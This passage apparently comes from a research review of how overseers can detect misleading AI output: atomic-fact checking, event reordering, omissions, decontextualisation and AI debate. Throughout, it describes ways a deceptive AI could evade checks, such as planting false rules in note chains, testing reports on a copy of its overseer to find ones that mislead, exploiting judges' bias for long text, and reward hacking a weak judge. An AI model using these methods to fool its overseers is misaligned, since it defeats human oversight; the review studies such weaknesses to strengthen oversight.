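Mistakes also tend to persist in long chains. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Such mistakes were uncommon, affecting about 6% of the rules by the later games, and Liu's agents had no reason to introduce them on purpose. But an agent that deliberately planted a false rule could expect the next note to repeat it more often than not, because its successor would have only one game in which to test the rule.

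## Do fact-checks of single statements miss misleading texts?

Ought's judges had to decide whether a claim followed from a few quotes. Comparing a plain statement with a reference work is easier, and AI models can do much of it. Since 2023, researchers have often measured the accuracy of long texts by splitting them into single statements and checking each one separately against a reference work. The invented drug report would get a perfect score on such a check because its three statements are true, even though it leaves out the placebo group.

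### Scoring a text fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method to measure how often language models make things up. It has three steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each hold a single piece of information.
2. Check each atomic fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Report the share of the facts that the source supports.

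For a text *y*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in *y*).

If the source supports 30 of the 40 atomic facts in a biography, the biography scores 75%. Min and colleagues split texts this finely because a sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

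People did the first checks by hand, on biographies written by three AI systems. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%, and those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Checking by hand cost about $4 a biography, so Min and colleagues automated the checks with language models. For each system, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the score from the hand checks. Newer methods such as *TriQua* (2026) still begin by splitting the text into atomic facts.

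The score does not reflect what a text leaves out. One of the paper's examples is a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen. The score also weights every fact equally. A biography with 39 harmless truths and one false accusation of murder scores 97.5%, though the weakest-link rule would reject it. Min and colleagues acknowledged these limits and warned that their method may not suit human-written text with "intentional or implicit deception". They designed it to catch invented facts, and it may do that well. Because it separates the parts of a text so completely, it is also a good way to study how splitting affects the evidence of deception.

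### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 literary texts and television transcripts, each with a correct summary. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, broke each summary into a list of events in the order they happened, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time, presenting each event as if it had happened after the one before.

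In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. Each event in the false version is true, but the outing with John comes first, so Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it.

To control how false a version was, Zheng and colleagues counted the pairs of events that it put in the wrong order and divided by the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* events. Suppose a report on the company and its director covers five events, which happened in this order:

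1. The director buys a house.
2. The company loses its main contract.
3. The director sells most of her shares.
4. A newspaper reveals that the company lost the contract.
5. The share price falls.

Disorder is the share of event pairs that a report puts in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs. A report that puts the sale before the loss of the contract, in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, has one wrong pair and a disorder of 0.1. A report in the order 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 has nine wrong pairs and a disorder of 0.9. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty based on disorder: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). A text with less disorder is closer to the truth, which makes the lie harder to detect.

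The measure gives every pair the same weight. Moving the director's sale hides possible insider dealing, while swapping the house and the contract would hardly mislead anyone, yet both give a disorder of 0.1. MontageLie's orders are also random within each level, whereas a company with something to hide would pick the swap that helped it most. Even so, two people checked 200 of the false versions and found that at least 96% at every level changed the meaning of the summary.

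### Reading the parts and reading the whole

Each detector received the source and a summary, and scored how well they matched. These are the AUC-ROC scores, where 50% is guessing, of three methods that all used gpt-4o-mini:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking atomic facts one by one | 50.85% | 51.06% | 50.24% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| Reading the whole summary | 68.77% | 66.39% | 63.17% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
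| Checking atomic facts and their order (DoveScore) | 69.06% | 68.27% | 65.80% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

Checking atomic facts was no better than guessing at telling true versions of a story from false ones, even when the story was told almost backwards. The method gave both versions high scores. The proof about identical parts predicts this result, and also that a stronger model would do no better.

When the same model read the whole summary, it did slightly better, scoring 64.23%, which is only 28% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The model had the entire source, so no context was missing, but it still had to work out the order of events from thousands of words and compare that with the summary, and it often failed. Splitting the summary had removed the evidence of deception, and putting the text back together recovered only a little of it.

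Even that small recovery may be partly due to the way the test was built. ROUGE-1, an older measure that counts the words two texts share and ignores their order, scored 53.96%. The correct and false summaries must therefore differ slightly in vocabulary, perhaps because people wrote the original summaries and a model wrote the false ones. Three methods that checked one sentence at a time scored between 51.62% and 56.63%, so it isn't clear that they detected the order.

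A judge can also read a whole text and still check it as if it were a list of facts. *FACTWASH* (2026) examined notes that AI systems rewrite and store for later use, a process that can present hearsay as established fact. A human labeller had flagged 20 rewritten notes as likely to mislead a later reader. A model judge, asked the same question, missed 14 of them. In its explanations, it wrote that a note had kept the "core fact" or the key information, which addresses whether the claim survived rather than what impression a reader would get. A newer model missed fewer notes but still missed some. The comparison used only one set of instructions and two models, so better instructions might help.

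### Checking the order as well

Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy, DoveScore, which keeps the splitting and adds a check on how the parts fit together. It first separates events from descriptions that have no place in time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks each of these against the source, as FActScore does. A model then sorts the correct events twice, once into the order that the source gives and once into the order that the summary implies. If *D* is the disorder between the two lists, the score is

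α × *S*<sub>E</sub> × (1 − *D*) + (1 − α) × *S*<sub>D</sub>,

where *S*<sub>E</sub> is the share of events that are correct, *S*<sub>D</sub> is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all the facts that are events.

On average, DoveScore beat the atomic-fact check by almost 15 points and the whole-text reading by one. Asking one well-chosen question about how the parts relate therefore worked about as well as reading the whole text. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on how people rejoin the parts, at least when they know which relation to check. Zheng and colleagues knew that the lies were about order, but DoveScore would still give the drug report 100%.

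At the extreme level, DoveScore did slightly worse than the whole-text reading, and its formula may explain why. Suppose the report on the director contains her five events and five descriptions, all true, but puts the sale before the loss of the contract. It scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Now suppose a second report has the events in the right order, but the checker wrongly rejects one of its five descriptions. That report scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. The checker's mistake lowers the honest report's score by 0.10, twice as much as the crucial swap lowers the deceptive report's score.

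A detector also has to accept honest stories told out of order. MontageLie includes its correct summaries retold with devices such as flashbacks, and the detectors scored these much like the originals. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes a newer test of reordered news that also includes truthful articles with flashbacks, so that a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything told out of order.

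### Newer models and the order of events

The models that Zheng and colleagues tested are now old, and gpt-4o-mini was small even in 2024. The closest results for current models come from *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how well models recover the order of events in a passage. The passage could narrate events in the wrong order, and so could a list that presented them. A DeepSeek model was right on 91% to 92% of the pairs it answered when at most one of these orders was wrong, but on only 74% when both were. GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, falling to 71% when both were wrong. Gemini did badly whenever the list order was wrong, regardless of the narration.

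These scores suggest that working out the order of events remains a source of error, though they are not comparable with an AUC-ROC on MontageLie, and a stronger 2026 model may well do better on both. The errors add up because a text has many pairs of events to order. Ten events form 45 pairs, so a model that gets 90% of pairs right will make four or five mistakes. It would give an honest text a disorder score of about 0.1, which matches the true disorder of one of MontageLie's extreme lies. The model would usually give the lie a higher score, but the scores of honest and deceptive texts would overlap.

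### Headlines that leave out the story

An omission, unlike a false order, need not conflict with the source. *What's Left Unsaid?* examined social media previews of news articles, each made up of a headline and a photograph. One headline read, "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". From the preview, the soldiers appear to be keeping order, but the article says that part of the military had just tried to overthrow the government.

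Half of the study's 6,000 previews were misleading. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the previews. Each model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone and from the full article, then labelled the preview misleading if the article substantially changed the first impression. The researchers kept only the previews on which both models agreed, and human annotators then agreed with 94% of the labels. Requiring both models to agree made the labels more reliable but removed borderline cases, so ordinary previews are probably harder to judge.

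The tested models saw both the preview and the full article. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| | Misleading previews caught | Harmless previews passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the task | 88% | 84% |

The smallest model in the table missed more than half of the misleading previews, although its input included the missing information. Larger models did much better. Training a small model to compare the reader's two impressions also helped a lot, and worked better than training it on the labels alone (75% caught). Some of this gain may come from learning how GPT-4.1 and Gemini tend to label, because the same procedure produced the training and test data. At the largest size, the version built for step-by-step reasoning caught no more misleading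 previews than the standard version and passed only 81% of the harmless previews.

About two thirds of the misleading previews left out background or conditions that readers needed. Most of the difficulty lay in noticing the omission, since models could usually repair such a headline once told what was wrong. On headlines that the researchers knew could be fixed, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 88% of the time when given the reason the preview was misleading, but only 27% of the time when it had to find the problem itself.

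*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that judge clinical notes. Clinicians checked the paper's list of omissions but did not label the notes independently, so the list may not match what doctors would count as failures.

The preview study did not include a detector that checked one statement at a time, so it can't show how much splitting would have added to the problem. It does show that access to the whole article isn't enough, and often a checker won't even have the fuller account. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that finds other reports from the same time, pairs them with each sentence of an article, and has a model write down what the other report includes and the sentence lacks. This turns an omission into a statement that someone can check. The method could work for the failed coup, which many outlets covered, but not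 for a placebo group that appears only in the hospital's own records.

### What a reader will conclude

Checkers with little context may still be able to tell what conclusion a text is leading its readers to. Yi tested this on the collection of 2,216 fact-checked messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and three models with downloadable weights received each claim with a few details, such as who made it, when, and in what setting, but did not see the fact-checkers' evidence. One claim was that US credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time, and the details included that the governor who posted it was criticising President Biden's economic policies.

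The five models were very good at predicting what a reader would conclude. Depending on the model, between 84% and 97% of the answers fully matched the reference answer in meaning. The models were much worse at identifying how a statement misled, for example by omission, exaggeration or fabrication. Yi scored this with macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a detector with 60% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all categories, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. On omission alone, the best F1 was 0.46.

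The same models scored from 0.26 to 0.61 on the intent of a statement. "Intent" here means the purpose that a message appears to serve, whatever the speaker believed. Four of the five models did better on intent than on the mechanism; the exception was Claude Fable 5, which scored 0.41 on intent and 0.52 on the mechanism. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because intent had three categories and the mechanism had seven, which made intent easier to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highest on intent, had also helped to prepare the reference answers.

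The result on readers' conclusions is more useful for divided oversight. An atomic-fact check never tests the conclusion that the drug works, because it is not one of the drug report's three statements. An overseer who sees only "150 of the 200 patients improved" could predict that readers will draw that conclusion, and could add it as a fourth statement. Whoever checks it would then have to ask how patients fared without the drug. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the related point that splitting a claim can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. Adding the likely conclusion would restore some of what was implied.

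Yi's study did not test this arrangement, and it provides little evidence about false alarms. Only 63 of the statements were not misleading, and the models were poor at recognising them, with F1 scores from 0.03 to 0.39. An overseer who assumed every statement was misleading would do well on this collection but would raise many false alarms in an honest organisation.

### When someone chooses the facts

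Nobody in these tests was trying to get past the detectors. A program picked MontageLie's false orderings at random, and the people who wrote the headlines and public statements had probably never heard of the models that would classify them. Two studies from November 2026 involve a deliberate deceiver that uses only true material.

In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents assemble series of authentic images, many with accurate captions, to suggest 544 false claims. Twelve other models then saw each whole series and judged the claim. GPT-6 Sol accepted the false claim 62% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 64%. When these two models saw images sampled from the same videos without that aim, they accepted the claims 8% and 1% of the time. Shuffling the sampled images changed the rates only slightly, to 7% and 2%.

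In this experiment, deliberate selection and arrangement did the damage, while random disorder did almost none, so tests that shuffle events at random may understate what a deceiver could do. Checking each post separately would not have solved the problem, since 93% of the series passed an independent audit of their individual posts. But models that saw the whole series were also fooled. They saw only what the deceiver chose to show and none of the original video, like an investor who reads a company's report without the trading records.

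Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found much the same with written posts about real events, although the models they tested were older. In one case, posts reported that a police officer was present when an attack began and, later, that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which neither post established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. A model judge that reviewed the posts along with five earlier analyses still accepted between 58% and 70% of the rumours.

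Checking one post at a time did help when the monitor checked whether each post, if accurate, would be enough to establish the claim, rather than whether the post was true. If a series pushed a claim strongly but no single post was enough to establish it, the model received a warning and could answer "uncertain". Its accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. So an overseer who sees only the claim and one part of the text can sometimes expose a deception that readers of the whole accept, because the overseer doesn't see the story that makes the claim seem plausible.

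The gain came partly from greater caution. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. With the monitor's help, the four models reached 68% to 77% in the more favourable of the test's two versions. The monitor also found no single sufficient post for 61% of the true claims in the version with real names. Many true conclusions need several pieces of evidence, and this check doesn't distinguish them from a false conclusion that someone has built from true pieces.

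The deceivers in both studies prepared their material without the advantage of testing it on the models they hoped to fool, but it still worked on models from several companies. An AI system with access to a copy of its own overseer could write thousands of accurate reports, test which ones left the copy with a false belief, and submit one of those.

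## Can a single claim carry enough context to be judged alone?

The monitor that checked posts one at a time at least had the claim that each post might support. An overseer who receives one sentence from a long report may not even know whom it is about. Decontextualisation is meant to solve this by rewriting a statement so that people can understand and check it without the surrounding text. If it worked perfectly, overseers could check small parts of a report without losing context.

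### One sentence at three levels

Suppose a report on France gives the country's population. An overseer could receive that sentence in any of three forms, the fullest of which is an example from *TriQua*:

- Bare: "It has a population of 64.5 million."
- With the name resolved: "France has a population of 64.5 million."
- With its qualifications: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments."

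Nobody can check a claim that gives a number without naming the country it describes. If the claim names France, an overseer can check it but may wrongly reject it, because a source that counts the overseas departments will give a higher number. The claim must also say that it excludes those departments for the overseer to know which number to look for.

Resolving the names in a claim is easier than supplying the rest of its context. *SoK* points out that a claim can stand alone grammatically without specifying which period, population, measure or version of the data it refers to. Such qualifications are common. *TriQua*, which records them separately from the core fact, attached at least one to 44% of the facts it extracted from biographies written by ChatGPT.

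### Too little context or too much

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes how hard it is to decide how much context to add to a claim. In its example, a text about the footballer Ann Jansson says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker might find evidence about a different Ann Jansson and accept the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. But if the rewritten claim also gives her date of birth and her club, it becomes several claims, and a source that doesn't mention her birthday no longer supports all of it.

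Gunjal and Durrett proposed that a rewritten claim should keep the meaning it had in the original text while adding as little as possible. Among the rewrites that keep the meaning, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. For example, identifying someone as a "Swedish footballer" is better than giving a date of birth because more documents mention it. This rule favours vague wording, so it is safe only if someone has already identified which qualifications are part of the meaning.

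They measured both kinds of mistake, using models that are now several generations old. On 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, a cautious rewriting prompt added too much context to 1.7% and a looser prompt to 9.6%. They also tested 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. The checker was 68.7% accurate on the original claims and 73.4% to 76.2% accurate on the rewritten ones. It still missed most unsupported claims, rejecting 22.4% of them before rewriting and at most 38.8% after.

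Methods also differ in what they count as one claim. Gunjal and Durrett cite earlier work in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. If one claim is false under either method, the same average biography scores about 95% with the first and 97% with the second.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) notes that decontextualisation partly undoes splitting by putting some of the separated facts back together. The checker may then not know which fact to judge. The paper proposes showing the checker each part alongside its context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a similar method that checks each part again alongside the full claim.

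*TriQua* instead scores the core fact and each qualification separately. The sentence about France has three scored pieces, so it would still score two thirds if the year were wrong. This helps people locate the error, but two thirds is a generous score for a false sentence. A stricter version rejects the whole claim if any piece fails. On short claims that came with evidence, its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 85.9%, compared with 86.2% when the same model judged each claim whole. With a smaller model the gap was wider, at 83.5% and 87.6%. Even careful splitting therefore gave no advantage on these short claims, though it might still help a checker that has to search for its own evidence.

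### Finding the evidence for each part

An overseer needs suitable evidence as well as a clear claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators highlighted the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each part. Qwen3-14B, a small model, then judged whether the rumours that had been settled were true or false.

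The model's input always included the whole rumour. Some versions added each part with its own highlighted sentences, and others repeated the evidence for the whole rumour after every part. Some versions also included verdicts on the parts, either from the annotators or from the model itself. The scores are macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours. Without splitting, the model scored 0.564.

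| Verdicts supplied on the parts | Evidence matched to each part | Same evidence repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators' verdicts | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| The model's own verdicts | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |

With matched evidence and the annotators' verdicts, splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.0625. That is about as much as a detector would gain if its precision and recall both rose from 56% to 63%. Repeating the evidence raised macro-F1 by only 0.0229, which could be due to chance.

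The larger gain depended on already knowing whether each part was true. Without verdicts on the parts, matched evidence did worse than not splitting. When Akhter and colleagues used the model's own verdicts, on a smaller set, repeated evidence did much worse. The model called 24% of the parts false when only 9% were, and it was right about only 28% of the parts it called false.

Akhter and colleagues also used a larger collection of claims from many fields, but they had no evidence matched to the parts of each claim and no verdicts on those parts. Adding the parts and repeating the evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

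Matching evidence to each part of a report could also make an omission harder to notice. The statement "150 of them improved" matches the records of the patients who took the drug. The placebo records match none of the report's statements, so a system that supplies only matching evidence would leave them out. An overseer with unsorted hospital records would have more to read, but might come across the placebo records.

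### When imperfect splits do little harm

Other work suggests that splitting mistakes can be rare and have little effect on scores. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checked AI answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts the answers cited. In a sample of 120 segments, most about a sentence long, a model had split 11 imperfectly. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three segments should have been split further, two splits left a reference such as "it" unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these by hand changed the scores of the 11 segments by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

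A manual check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) had a similar result. Of 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers, one misstated the original text and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text.

These results are compatible with those of Akhter and colleagues, who measured whether splitting improved the final verdict. Kartáč and colleagues measured how much bad splits changed a score, using a splitter that could read everything since the last heading. They also found that a model's scores agreed much better with those of veterinary experts when it scored claims separately than when it gave one overall score. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation was 0.73 for separate scores and 0.33 for an overall score. But the experts had also scored one claim at a time, which favoured separate scoring.

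Their method also avoids giving every fact equal weight. It rates the harm a claim could do if it were wrong from 1 to 5, then raises that rating to the power 2.426. Suppose the false accusation of murder in the 40-fact biography rated 5 and the 39 harmless truths rated 1. Instead of 97.5%, the biography would score

39 / (39 + 5<sup>2.426</sup>) ≈ 44%.

An omission has no such weight because it isn't among the claims, and Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address omissions.

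### How large a part should be

The best size for a claim depends on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, gave several small models claims containing different numbers of facts. When the models could look up evidence, one was most confident about claims with a single fact and another about claims with four.

Lu and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to split a claim further, rewarding it if the checker became more confident. On claims from PerplexityAI's biographies, this raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose but accuracy barely improved overall, and some results got worse. For claims with four facts, a checker that could look up evidence was more confident with the program's splits than with those from any other method, but it was right only 65%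 of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the others. Rewarding confidence favours parts that are easy for the checker to judge, whether or not they preserve the text's meaning.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a splitter on the accuracy of the checker's verdicts and on the quality of the parts. It produced about eight parts per text and reached a macro-F1 of 71.8%. A method that produced about 23 parts scored 65.5%, and Lu and colleagues' method, which produced fewer than two, scored 65.9%. On long chatbot answers, Lu and colleagues' method caught 8% of the unsupported answers, while the new splitter caught half. The number of parts wasn't the only difference between the methods, since Lu and colleagues used a different checker, and another method that produced about eight parts scored 69.8%.

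Before it splits a sentence, the splitter identifies relations such as cause, time, comparison and negation, so that the parts can preserve them. If the report on the director falsely said that she sold her shares *before* the company lost its contract, one part would keep the word "before", and an overseer with both dates could reject that part.

But the word "before" never appears in the misleading report, so readers have to infer the order. Magomere and colleagues require every part to follow from the original text and add nothing to it. This rule is sensible for preventing invented claims, but a splitter that follows it has to leave out the false implication.

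### No guarantee that the truth survives

*SoK* reviews 121 works, including laws and technical standards, on formal methods for fact-checking. Formal methods produce results, such as proofs, that a separate program can check. The review found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth, and it lists this as an open problem. The search wasn't exhaustive, so such a criterion may exist elsewhere. One suggested starting point is to state the requirement in natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with ordinary sentences, and test existing splitters against it.

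Tran, Mai and Le (2026) proved in *CREDENCE* that repairing bad splits by fixed rules always finishes and never increases the number of places where separate claims are still joined. The proof assumes a program that analyses grammar perfectly. Their system then uses a language model for a second stage of repairs, which has no such guarantee because the model can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. They also measure how many of the original names, dates and numbers appear in at least one part.

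Their example is a sentence that dates Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity to 1905 and his Nobel Prize to 1921. Suppose a faulty splitter swapped the dates, so that one part had Einstein publishing the theory in 1921 and the other had him winning the prize in 1905. The split would still score 100% on this measure because every name and date would be present. Tran and colleagues measure similarity of meaning separately, but their repair step doesn't use that measure to reject a split.

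Translating claims into logic has the same problem. A program can prove that a formula follows from the evidence, but the proof applies only to the formula, not to the original sentence. If the translation dropped "excluding overseas departments", the proof would be what *SoK* calls a "confidently wrong certificate".

### Text by someone who profits from the loss

The reassuring results on splitting come from text whose writers had no reason to exploit the splitter. In such text, context is lost by accident, and a trivial claim can lose it as easily as a crucial one. If 13 claims in 410 need more context, a report with 40 claims will contain about one such claim, and it probably won't be the most important. But a writer who benefits from the loss can make sure that it affects the most important claim. An average change of 0.006 is weak evidence about that case, because the writer needs only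 one important claim to be misjudged.

Such a writer could exploit how little of the text a splitter reads. Magomere and colleagues' splitter is given two sentences on either side of the one it is rewriting. In one test, *TriQua* processed texts in chunks of about 300 characters, with only the preceding chunk as context. A clinic could explain on page 2 that "recovered" means "went home", and write on page 40 that most of its patients recovered. A splitter working without page 2 would pass on the claim without the definition. The overseer might confirm the claim from the clinic's records, which use the word the same way, while readers who had forgotten the definition believed the patients were cured. Searching the whole document for definitions would help, but someone would have to read more of what the clinic wrote.

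No search of the document can recover context that the writer left out. *SoK* gives as examples a real quotation without the sentence that qualified it, an authentic photograph from another event, and a correct statistic attached to the wrong group. Existing tools can certify that small changes to an item, such as swapping a word for a synonym, won't alter a detector's verdict, but they don't cover these cases, where the item stays the same and its context changes. In Ought's experiment, a splitter working only from the quotes "rich kids" and "slumming brats" could not have discovered that the film's activists were adults.

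A splitter can still be useful when it fails. Magomere and colleagues' splitter can flag a sentence as impossible to decontextualise. Overseers could then ask the writer for the missing context, such as when the director sold her shares. An honest company can answer easily, while a dishonest one has to reveal the date, refuse, or risk a lie that someone can check. The drug report would prompt no such question, because its three statements make sense on their own once the drug is named.

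## Can an opponent who sees everything lead the judge to the flaw?

Someone with all the hospital's records would soon notice that the drug report leaves out the placebo group. In AI debate, a second AI system does this job and is rewarded for exposing faults in the first one's answer. The judge still rules on only a small part of the work, but an opponent who has seen the rest helps choose which part.

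### From a large claim to a small one

In recursive debate, one AI system, Alice, gives an answer and splits her case for it into subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute. Alice splits that subclaim, Bob picks again, and they continue until they reach a subclaim the judge can easily settle. If Alice is wrong about that subclaim, she loses the whole debate.

In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function step by step, and Bob disputes the step that uses a library (a collection of ready-made code). Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to find out which version the live system runs, without needing to understand the program.

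Debate can greatly reduce the work of stating and checking an argument. If every claim has ten subclaims and the debate goes down six levels, the full argument ends in a million small claims, but Alice has to state only 60 subclaims during the debate and the judge rules on one.

But if Bob disputes a true subclaim, Alice can defend it and win with a wrong answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him great power through a few key phrases. The legislators who passed the laws didn't realise what those phrases did. A rival drafter who knew the law equally well could have pointed to the phrases and explained their effect. The proof about identical parts doesn't rule this out, because the rival has read the whole law and the verdict depends on what the rival disputes.

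### Stories that the judges could not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an opponent can make up for what a judge hasn't seen. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments but not the story. A program marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

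| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate brought human judges close to the level an earlier study estimated for people who had the whole story, and it closed about 60% of the gap for AI judges. Unlike the second expert in Ought's experiment, these debaters could explain what a quote left out.

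When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges of debates became more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one. With the same kind of selection, judges who heard only one adviser became less accurate. This is some evidence that a persuasive liar is less dangerous when an equally persuasive opponent argues against them.

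The marked quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. When human judges of debates got the answer wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. An opponent who sees everything therefore also has to recognise what matters. The models had also been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, and Khan and colleagues didn't know whether debate would work on deceptive models.

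In earlier experiments, debates of only one or two rounds hadn't helped judges on the same kind of question. Training debaters had also failed to make judges significantly more accurate until *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Some of the benefit in the story experiment came from debaters fetching evidence the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that advantage by showing judges both the problem and a proposed answer. The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles. The same model that proposed the answer also served as a critic, stating whether it agreed with the answer and arguing its case.

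In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing the proposer alone, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. These two factors plausibly explain why the critic didn't help, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement.

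Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The final accuracy was still only a little better than chance, perhaps because people had no verified quotations.

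AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

Training the debaters against a judge is a harder test, because they tend to find its weaknesses during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems with a weaker model's verdicts as the main reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without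 it, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the objections kept getting longer, and the critic won nearly every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them, but they acknowledge that a word limit also stops critics from explaining complicated faults. An opponent who supplies context can also use it to manipulate the overseer, which low-bandwidth oversight tries to avoid.

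In all these experiments, the judge read a complete answer or exchange. The results support using an opponent, but they don't show that debaters can follow many levels of subclaims down to a flaw.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tried such debates with people and reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

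To illustrate it, they asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, meaning factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is far beyond any published method. The honest debater cites the test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims:

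1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would have no factors, so the honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. If she could always tell whether the smaller factor lay above or below a given number, she could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times. She can't factor it, so she has to guess, and each later split forces another guess. The dishonest debater doesn't know the factors either, so cross-examining a saved copy of him wouldn't reveal them.

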